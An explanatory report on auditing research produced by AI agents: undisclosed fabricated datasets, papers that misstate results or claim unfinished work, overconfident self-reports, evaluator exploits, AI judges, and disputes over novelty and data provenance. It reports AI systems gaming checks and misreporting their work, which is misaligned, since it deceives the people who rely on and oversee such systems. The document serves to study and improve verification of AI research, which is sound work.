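In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) examined Agent Laboratory and The AI Scientist v2, two systems that carry out research projects from idea to finished paper. The systems had to find methods for classifying sequences of colored shapes. In one experiment, the team secretly flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels, so that even a perfect method should score only about 80% or 70%. The AI Scientist reported scores over 97% in four of its 20 runs. In those runs it had often used only part of the supplied data or made up its own, sometimes without mentioning this in the paper. Agent Laboratory also made up a dataset in one run. It recorded in its log that it did this to speed up training or prototyping, but it did not disclose the switch in its paper.

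The team then measured how well an AI auditor, Gemini 2.5 Flash, could detect four kinds of flaw. For each kind, the team collected 200 projects, half with the flaw, and planted flaws where natural examples were too rare.

| Flaw | Accuracy from the paper alone | Accuracy with logs and code |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable choice of benchmark | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Test data used in training | 45.5% | 80.0% |
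| Misleading choice of metric | 49.0% | 73.5% |
| Reporting only the best results | 53.5% | 70.0% |
| Overall | 51.4% | 74.0% |

The papers alone were almost useless to this auditor, since guessing would be right 50% of the time. With logs and code, it caught 78% of the flawed projects but also flagged 30% of the sound ones, so where flaws are rare, most of the projects it flagged would be sound. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the logs from that of the code, and the planted flaws may have been easier to find than natural ones. Even so, it supports the team's recommendation that journals require logs and code for papers by AI systems.

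In a later study, *Into the Unknown*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) used open research problems from physics, chemistry and other fields. They asked ten scientists, nearly all with ties to US national laboratories, for unpublished follow-ups to their own papers. Nine AI agents each wrote one paper on each of the 15 topics. GPT-6 Astra then judged each of the 135 papers four times against its code and logs, using criteria that the scientists had reviewed.

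Of these papers, 114 failed the integrity check. In 90 the paper didn't match the code, in 85 the reported numbers contradicted the evidence, and in 68 the paper falsely claimed that the agent had completed some piece of work. Many had more than one of these defects. The instructions also required agents to supply files and records such as a timestamped plan from before the evaluation, training logs for each seed and a list of what they had tried. In 128 cases these were inadequate.

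A paper failed if it missed a single criterion, but 104 papers would still have failed if allowed to miss 10% of the criteria. The choice of judge matters more than the strictness of the check. The official judge, GPT-6 Astra, also wrote 15 of the papers, and 11 of those passed, more than for any other agent. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues had a different company's model judge 30 of the papers, it passed twice as many as the official judge did. The figure of 114 is therefore best read as one judge's count.

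Alfaqeeh and colleagues also checked 256 numbers from 18 of the papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, metric or run. A check that only searched the files for the number would have accepted 87% to 95% of these errors. A log therefore has to link each number in the paper to the run that produced it.

The team built a program that looks for such links by comparing the words around a number with the labels in the files. Human annotators agreed with 78 of the 85 links it certified. But it certified only 23% of the numbers, and people could trace most of the others, so a missing link is a reason to look more closely, not evidence of fraud.

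Checking the logs can also clear a result of reward hacking. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) examined two papers by AI agents and the logs behind them, and found no significant reward hacking. The log analysis did find two other behaviors relevant to safety.

### Why a model's own account is not enough

A log can reveal omissions that the model itself missed, though reading it takes longer than asking the model what it did. In one of the projects that Lee and colleagues inspected, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two sizes, but its launch script left out the four runs at one size. The agent then wrote a program to check that all its experiments were complete, using the launch script's list instead of the original plan. The program reported "41/41", and the agent relied on it in later reviews. Comparing the log with the plan would have revealed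 the four missing runs.

*Self-Reports Are Not Verification* (Pan, Zhou and Hu, 2026) measured the problem using Contexto, a word game in which every claim has an exact answer. The game ranks each guess by how close its meaning is to a hidden word. Language models guided an evolutionary search for the word. For each proposal, the models gave a reason and the probability that it would rank in the top 100.

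| Model | Average stated chance of a top-100 rank | Actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 14B | 47.7% | 10.0% |
| Gemma-4 12B | 75.3% | 12.3% |
| Ministral-3 14B | 67.9% | 7.3% |

The models therefore overstated their success by factors of 4.8 to 9.3. In one case, where the hidden word was "fever", the model gave its proposal an 80% chance, but the best rank it achieved was 5,053.

The stated reasons were also a poor guide to the search. Each new proposal could draw on the reason given for its parent, so the team replayed 754 steps with that reason removed or replaced by filler or an unrelated reason. None of these changes detectably affected the next proposals. An auditor who read the reasons in order might see a line of thought that had little influence on the direction of the search.

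The study covered one word game and fairly small models, so the factors may not apply to larger models. The search also selected proposals by rank alone, which gave the models no incentive to be accurate, but this is true of most searches. A log can still include a model's explanations if it keeps them separate from the evaluator's scores.

### Where OpenAI's Navier–Stokes strategy came from

Lean confirmed OpenAI's proof that a fluid under a smooth force can blow up, but no proof checker can show where the strategy came from. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had been using forces in a similar way to make related equations blow up, including the Euler equations for fluids without viscosity. They had worked with several AI models and put their drafts into OpenAI's Codex.

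According to Howlett in *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy*, Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had heard of their progress and then adopted the same method. Scientific American (2026) reports that Buckmaster also asked Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI about the Codex sessions. By Buckmaster's account, Bubeck said the model had not had access to them but did not answer whether its training had included user data. Buckmaster has said he doesn't know whether OpenAI used their data and is not accusing anyone of it.

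OpenAI says it began the effort on September 1 after hearing rumors that two Millennium Prize problems had been solved. It denies that its researchers or agents saw any of the pair's work before its release. It "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models, but considers this unlikely.

The two sides also describe the methods differently. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying the approaches "appear to be different", while Howlett describes the Navier–Stokes methods as similar. Both may be partly right, because OpenAI's agents solved the Euler problem without a force and the Navier–Stokes problem with one.

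Similarity is weak evidence of copying here because the agents could have found the strategy without private data. Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed the basic strategy years earlier, two of the four official options allow a force, and the agents could read a cached copy of the internet. The rumors may have helped OpenAI in another way, since knowing that a problem is within reach makes it easier to justify the resources needed to attack it.

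Several kinds of record could narrow the dispute.

| Question | Record that could help | What would remain open |
|---|---|---|
| Did OpenAI's staff suggest the strategy? | All prompts and human messages, with times | Advice that nobody wrote down |
| Did a person or agent open the Codex sessions? | Access logs for stored user data | Copies outside the logged system |
| Where did the agents first find the strategy? | Their messages and the pages they had read by then | Ideas that the model had learned in training |
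| Did training include data from the sessions? | A list of training files for each version of the model | Whether the data made any difference |

OpenAI says it offered to show the pair all its prompts. The prompts would be a good start on the first question, especially if an outside service had timestamped them during the effort. The auditor would also need records of what OpenAI's staff did between prompts, which included moving agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and using Codex to pass the most useful insights between groups of agents.

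The training question is the hardest. OpenAI had been training the model since August 28 and gave the agents a newer version partway through, so an auditor would need the list of training files for both versions. Buckmaster and Alpöge could supply dated drafts, and searching the files for them would find copied passages but could miss paraphrases. A match wouldn't show that the passage had mattered. OpenAI could repeat the effort, which originally cost millions of dollars, with a version of the model that had no data from the sessions. If that version found the same strategy, the drafts weren't necessary, but a failure might be due to chance or some other difference between the models.

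Buckmaster and Alpöge can't inspect most of these records. The blog post *your data never left your computer* (2026) points out that even a large customer can't search a provider's internal systems. A customer who wants to know what happened to a session has to ask the provider and then decide whether to believe the answer.

In *Navier–Stokes, AI and the future of research in mathematics* (2026), an anonymous Belgian researcher objects that OpenAI's manuscript names only "OpenAI" as its author, so readers can't distinguish the work of its staff from that of its agents. A log of human interventions would also allow credit to be stated more precisely, even if the dispute over data were never settled.

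### Secrets, private data and sheer length

Companies may refuse to publish logs that reveal their prompts or search methods. They can publish the final hash immediately and show the log to an auditor under a confidentiality agreement. They can also build the chain from a hash of each entry's text rather than the text itself. The company can then black out an entry and supply only its hash, and the auditor can still check the rest of the chain. Each entry should include random characters, because otherwise an outsider could guess a short secret and confirm the guess by hashing it. The public still has to trust the auditor. The auditor should be able to see any entry on request, since a company could black out the entries that matter.

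An auditor can search training data for Buckmaster's drafts without reading anyone else's conversations. A program could hash every run of 20 words in the drafts and in the training files and report only the matches, though it would miss reworded passages. The auditor would also need a record of the account's settings at the time. According to Axios, OpenAI says it doesn't train on enterprise customers' data by default, and users of personal ChatGPT accounts can opt out. If a user later asks the company to delete data, it can erase the text of a log entry and keep its hash, which leaves the chain intact.

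Some provenance logs are too long for anyone to read in full. The agents in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes effort sent 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion tokens (words or parts of words). At 250 words a minute, a person would need more than 700 years to read all of it without a break.

Most questions concern a small part of the log. If the winning program has 40 ancestors, an auditor can read 40 edits and skip the thousands of candidates that did not lead to it. A checklist also helps. *FARS* (2026), which describes a system that wrote 166 papers, asks reviewers to compare each paper with its code, logs and raw data and look for eight kinds of integrity failure, such as invented references. AI auditors can search the rest of the log. Given the false alarms that Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah measured, these auditors should cite the exact entries behind each alarm so that a person can check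 them.

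## Who audits, and how false claims are corrected

Almost nobody has the job of rebuilding an evaluator or reading a search log. Rival research groups and volunteers exposed most of the errors in the cases above. Each of the institutions that people rely on to certify results checks only part of a claim.

### Record keepers

Packomania, a website Eckard Specht has maintained since 1998, lists the best known circle packings. In 2026 it accepted ten packings that Wes Sander had found with a small AI search on a home computer. Each places between 101 and 114 circles of any size in a unit square, and the sums of the radii are 2.4% to 5.4% above the previous records. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (Sander, 2026) reports that the search took about eight hours and cost $27.72 in language model fees. A separate checker with no tolerance confirmed every packing.

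The records are valid, but they are weaker evidence about AI than the paper's title suggests. Sander's starting program, a standard optimizer, had already beaten all ten old records before the language model proposed anything. The paper's totals imply that this program made about three quarters of the overall gain. The old records were also weak. The one for 102 circles was 5.055, lower than the 5.164 for 101 circles, so anyone could have beaten it by adding a tiny circle to a gap in the 101-circle packing. The records for 103, 105 and 106 circles were below 5.164 too. An entry in a table of records shows that a packing is valid and better than the last one, but not how anyone found it or how hard others had tried.

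Thomas Bloom, a mathematician at the University of Manchester, launched the Erdős Problems website in 2023. By August 2026 it listed 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026). When a problem is ambiguous, Bloom chooses the most sensible version. Since August 2025 anyone has been able to comment, and the comments can amount to expert review. When Wouter van Doorn, who works for a customer service company, posted a partial solution, Terence Tao objected to a step, and van Doorn persuaded him that the step was correct.

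Such a site depends on people who can leave at any time, and Tao has since stepped away to focus on his own work. Bloom told Quanta Magazine that people now post 100- to 200-page papers that an AI system has written and checked, and that "no human is going to read" them.

### Committees, journals, prizes and bounties

Many computing conferences have artifact-evaluation committees, which test the code and data behind accepted papers. The Association for Computing Machinery awards separate badges for available artifacts, working artifacts, and results that another team has reproduced with them. These checks catch missing files and misreported numbers. But the committee usually runs the authors' own evaluator, so a GPU kernel that returns an answer left in memory could earn a badge. Another badge, for results that a team obtained without the authors' artifacts, is a much better test for exploits,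 but few papers earn it. Participation is usually voluntary, and a failure seldom affects a paper's acceptance.

Journal referees judge the argument and the methods, but rarely rerun a search. *Nature* published both the A-Lab and AlphaChip papers. But a journal can attach a correction or retraction to the published paper, which outside critics can't do. *Scientific American* reports that mathematics editors already receive more AI proofs than they can vet.

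The Clay Mathematics Institute considers a solution for a prize only if it appeared in a recognized outlet at least two years earlier and mathematicians have generally accepted it. Grigori Perelman posted his proof of the Poincaré conjecture in 2002 and 2003, and the institute awarded him the prize in 2010. Waiting gives readers time to find subtle errors, but the rule applies only to the prize and does not stop anyone from announcing a solution immediately. According to Voss (2026), in *AI Ethics Row Over OpenAI's Navier-Stokes Proof*, OpenAI does not intend to claim the money for its Navier–Stokes proof, so the rule does not constrain the company.

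Bounties usually reward answers. Erdős offered from $10 to thousands of dollars for solutions, and a foundation in Iowa has promised to keep paying. Valsorda's bounty for the elliptic-curve seeds worked well because he could check a claim with a short program. When checking is hard, a bounty attracts more claims without paying anyone to examine them. The ERROR project at the University of Bern instead pays reviewers to look for mistakes in published papers, with a bonus for any they find.

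Volunteers on social media have no formal power, but they're often the fastest auditors. They exposed the memory exploit behind Sakana AI's speedups. They choose what to examine, so they may never check an obscure result.

### Checking whether a result is new

A correct proof or valid construction may not be new. No evaluator in the search tests for novelty, so it needs a separate audit.

In October 2025 OpenAI staff announced old solutions as new ones. Scientific American's *Is AI on the precipice of revolutionizing math?* describes how the mathematician Mehtaab Sawhney asked ChatGPT about an Erdős problem and got a reference to a published solution. He and Mark Sellke, who had recently joined OpenAI, then used ChatGPT to find published solutions to nine more problems and partial solutions to another 11.

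The claim became stronger as people repeated it. Sellke wrote that the ten problems were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice president, then announced that GPT-5 had solved ten "previously unsolved" problems. According to Fortune (2025), Bloom called this "a dramatic misrepresentation" because GPT-5 had found papers that he hadn't known about. Weil deleted the post. Checking the ten proofs would not have revealed the mistake, since all of them could have been correct. But the model's output consisted of references to earlier work, and asking Bloom before the announcement would have exposed the mistake.

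Two hobbyists, Kevin Barreto and Liam Price, made a similar mistake that Christmas. They posted a GPT-5.2 proof of Erdős Problem 333, believing it was the first Erdős problem an AI system had solved on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had published a solution in 1977. In January 2026 the pair solved Problem 728, for which nobody could find an earlier solution. Tao wrote at the time that people had later found solutions in the literature to most of the problems AI had previously solved.

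The Kakeya sets that Georgiev and colleagues studied show how to compare a new construction with an old one. AlphaEvolve's four-dimensional set, for primes p that are one more than a multiple of 4, contains at most about

p⁴/8 + 19p³/32 + 11p²/16

points. Bukh and Chao (2021), in *Sharp density bounds on the finite field Kakeya problem*, had already given a construction for every dimension d. Its leading coefficient is 1/2^(d − 1), and the next is

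(d + 1 − 2^(2 − d)) / 2^(d − 1).

For d = 4 these are 1/8 and (5 − 1/4)/8 = 19/32, the same as AlphaEvolve's. Any improvement must therefore be in the p² term or lower, and for p = 101 the p² term is only about 0.05% of the total. After a trivial change of variables, the two sets turned out to be identical outside a three-dimensional part of the space. Nobody had explicitly given AlphaEvolve the older paper, though it may have been in its language model's training data.

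Literature searches also miss earlier results. After an AI system solved Erdős Problem 281, a user of the website noticed that an old theorem by Rogers made the problem much easier. Few papers cite the theorem, and it doesn't seem to be available online. A late find like this may also explain why Quanta Magazine credits Google DeepMind's search through 700 Erdős problems with four new solutions and nine old ones instead of five and eight.

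A novelty audit should begin before the announcement. The claimants can search for the result under several formulations, including more general ones, and AI systems are now good at this. They can then compare numbers that identify a construction, such as the coefficients above, with those in earlier work, and write to the record keeper and a few specialists. If they find nothing, they should report "we found no earlier solution", with the date and a list of where they looked, because no search can prove novelty and a single earlier reference would refute it.

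### Cheap claims and expensive checks

Suppose an AI system can write a plausible 150-page proof for $300, and a specialist who charges $100 an hour needs 30 hours to check it. Checking the proof then costs $3,000, ten times as much as writing it. If one proof in 20 is right, finding each correct one will take an average of $60,000 of specialists' time, and most specialists have other work to do.

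A formal proof shifts much of this work back to the claimant, though laboratory findings can't be checked this way. Translating a proof into Lean can take a lot of computing, but when Sutherland ran nanoda at MIT, it checked the 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis in 28 minutes. Editors could reasonably ask for a Lean version of any long AI proof, and then have referees concentrate on the statement, the novelty and the explanation.

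The strain is visible at arXiv, the server where researchers post papers before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) gives arXiv's submission figures.

| Month | Submissions |
|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 |
| September 2024 | 20,569 |
| September 2026 | 40,363 |

The first doubling took about eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also led to almost 9,000 support tickets, more than one for every five papers. On October 1, arXiv temporarily limited each submitter to two papers a month while it improves its moderation and works out what to expect of authors who use AI. theHigherGeometer (2026) noted on Mastodon that the limit applies to all subjects combined and that rejected papers count toward it.

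Submissions still rose to a record 42,152 in October, 4.4% more than in September, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). One month is weak evidence that the cap has failed, because submissions might have risen further without it. But the cap applies to whoever submits the paper, so a group can avoid it by dividing submissions among co-authors, as the astronomy blogger telescoper (2026) pointed out on the cap's second day.

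Even a perfect cap would only reduce the number of papers. The moderators do not certify results, and Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content “Welcome but Unenforceable”* (2026) quotes a comment that arXiv's mission is to share research quickly and freely, not to check its quality.

### The Fields medalists' letter

On September 11, 2026, three days after OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof, 25 winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honor in mathematics, published a joint letter. Tao (2026), a signatory, posted the text in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. The signatories call solving problems "only a tool and proxy" for understanding, and argue that companies treat famous problems as benchmarks. They write that companies often rush to announce solutions, leaving no time to write them up properly, isolate the new ideas or cite earlier work. They say this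 raises severe questions of attribution and plagiarism.

The medalists' letter doesn't mention verification or question whether any result is correct, although Voss reports that they criticized AI companies for putting speed ahead of verification. By then OpenAI had published a Lean version of its proof. Lean can't explain the proof to people or trace its ideas to their sources, which is the work the medalists were asking for.

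The letter had over 7,000 signatures a week later, according to Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). In one of the two responses, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind predicted that the medalists' objections "will not age well". He argued that standards of proof have changed before, and that a community of mathematicians can work out what an AI result means after its release, as it has done with very long human proofs.

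Gowers (2026), in *Why I didn't sign the Fields medallists' letter*, agrees that mathematics faces a crisis but disagrees that understanding is everyone's primary goal. He says many mathematicians, himself included, mainly want to solve problems and value understanding because it helps them do that. He discloses that OpenAI has given him early and free access to its models but has never paid him.

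This disagreement affects what an audit should include. Someone who only wants to know whether a theorem is true can stop once the proof kernels agree and the statement is right. The signatories consider a result unfinished until it also has a readable account and proper citations.

### How long corrections took

| Claim | What happened | Time after the claim |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system was the first to solve Erdős Problem 333 | A user cited Erdős's 1977 paper | A few hours |
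| A Lean proof refutes the Collatz conjecture | A researcher reduced it to a short contradiction | Three days |
| Sakana AI's system speeds up GPU operations by up to 381 times | Users reran the published programs, and the company admitted the exploit | Four days |
| An AI tool raised materials discoveries by 44% | MIT disowned the data | About half a year |
| The A-Lab made 41 new compounds | The team corrected its paper after an outside re-analysis | Over two years |
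| AlphaChip's layouts match or beat those of human experts | *Nature* published an addendum after outside studies | About three years |

The three fastest cases in the table all involved public material that one person could check at a desk. They were also the easiest kinds of claim to check, so their speed is limited evidence for releasing results openly and letting the public find the errors. The A-Lab's critics had X-ray scans to work with and published their re-analysis in 2024, but the correction came only in 2026. Openness can also expose an error without fixing the record. Nine months after Sakana AI's admission, a results page still listed the old speedups.

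The table also contains only errors that somebody caught. Famous claims attract readers, but most of the 42,000 papers posted to arXiv in October will not get that kind of attention. The average correction time could therefore be short even if many errors are never corrected.

Another proposal is for claimants to pay for an audit and publish it with the result. OpenAI did something close to this in May 2026. When it disproved Erdős's conjecture about unit distances, it released a companion paper in which nine mathematicians assessed the proof and gave a simpler version. Such an audit would have stopped the October 2025 claim before anyone read it. It would probably have helped less with the A-Lab and AlphaChip papers, which had already passed journal peer review.

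The weakness of this approach is that the company chooses the auditors. Jacob Tsimerman, one of the nine, announced in July that he was leaving academia for OpenAI. Nothing suggests that this affected his assessment, and anyone can check the proof. When the data are confidential, as in Google's internal comparisons of chip layouts, readers would have to trust the auditors.

Companies may also object that they could lose priority if a rival announces first during an audit. They can largely avoid this risk by publishing a timestamped hash of the result and waiting for the audit before making any claims.

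A third option is to fund auditors who don't depend on the claimant, though independence alone doesn't make an audit fast. In the chip-placement dispute, the San Diego team worked without access to Google's own chip designs. It published its first study two years after the *Nature* paper and was still updating it in late 2025. Money would have helped with the computing, but it wouldn't have given the team access to those designs. The better argument for funding is that paid auditors can examine a random sample of results, including dull ones that volunteers would ignore.

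For proofs, constructions and programs, open release seems best, if it includes everything needed for a check and the claimants have already searched for earlier work. For laboratory findings and confidential designs, the recorded delays are a reason for an independent audit before the announcement. Funders could pay for the audit from a pool that companies contribute to but don't control.

### What a correction should contain

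Deleting a false claim, as Weil did, stops it from spreading but doesn't inform the people who have already read it. A correction should appear wherever the claim did, with the original still available and clearly marked. A journal normally publishes a correction if the paper's main result still holds, and should retract the paper if the evidence no longer supports that result.

If a result exploited the evaluator, the correction should also describe the exploit precisely enough for other teams using the same evaluator to check their own work. Preferably, it should include a short program that reproduces the exploit.

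A correction should list every affected result, with the old and new scores. Readers can't tell from Sakana AI's phrase "a small percentage of cases" whether a particular GPU kernel is affected. The A-Lab's correction was better in this respect because it gave the reasons for each change in the count.

Finally, the team should publish the repaired evaluator and use it to rescore every result, including those nobody has questioned. The team should also confirm that the new version rejects the exploit and still accepts results known to be good, since a hasty repair can introduce new errors.

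Suppose a team has published five record-breaking sets of points, then learns that its evaluator used the length stated in each list without counting the points. The team's correction notice would name the faulty evaluator version and include a list of ten points with a stated length of 1,000 to demonstrate the error. Using its log, the team would report that 212 of 8,000 candidates had false lengths, including two of the five published sets. After a recount, one of the two is still a record, and the other drops from 1,000 points to 10. The team would release the new evaluator, which counts the points, along with the old and new scores for all 8,000 candidates. It would send the notice to the record keeper and to anyone who had built on the withdrawn set.
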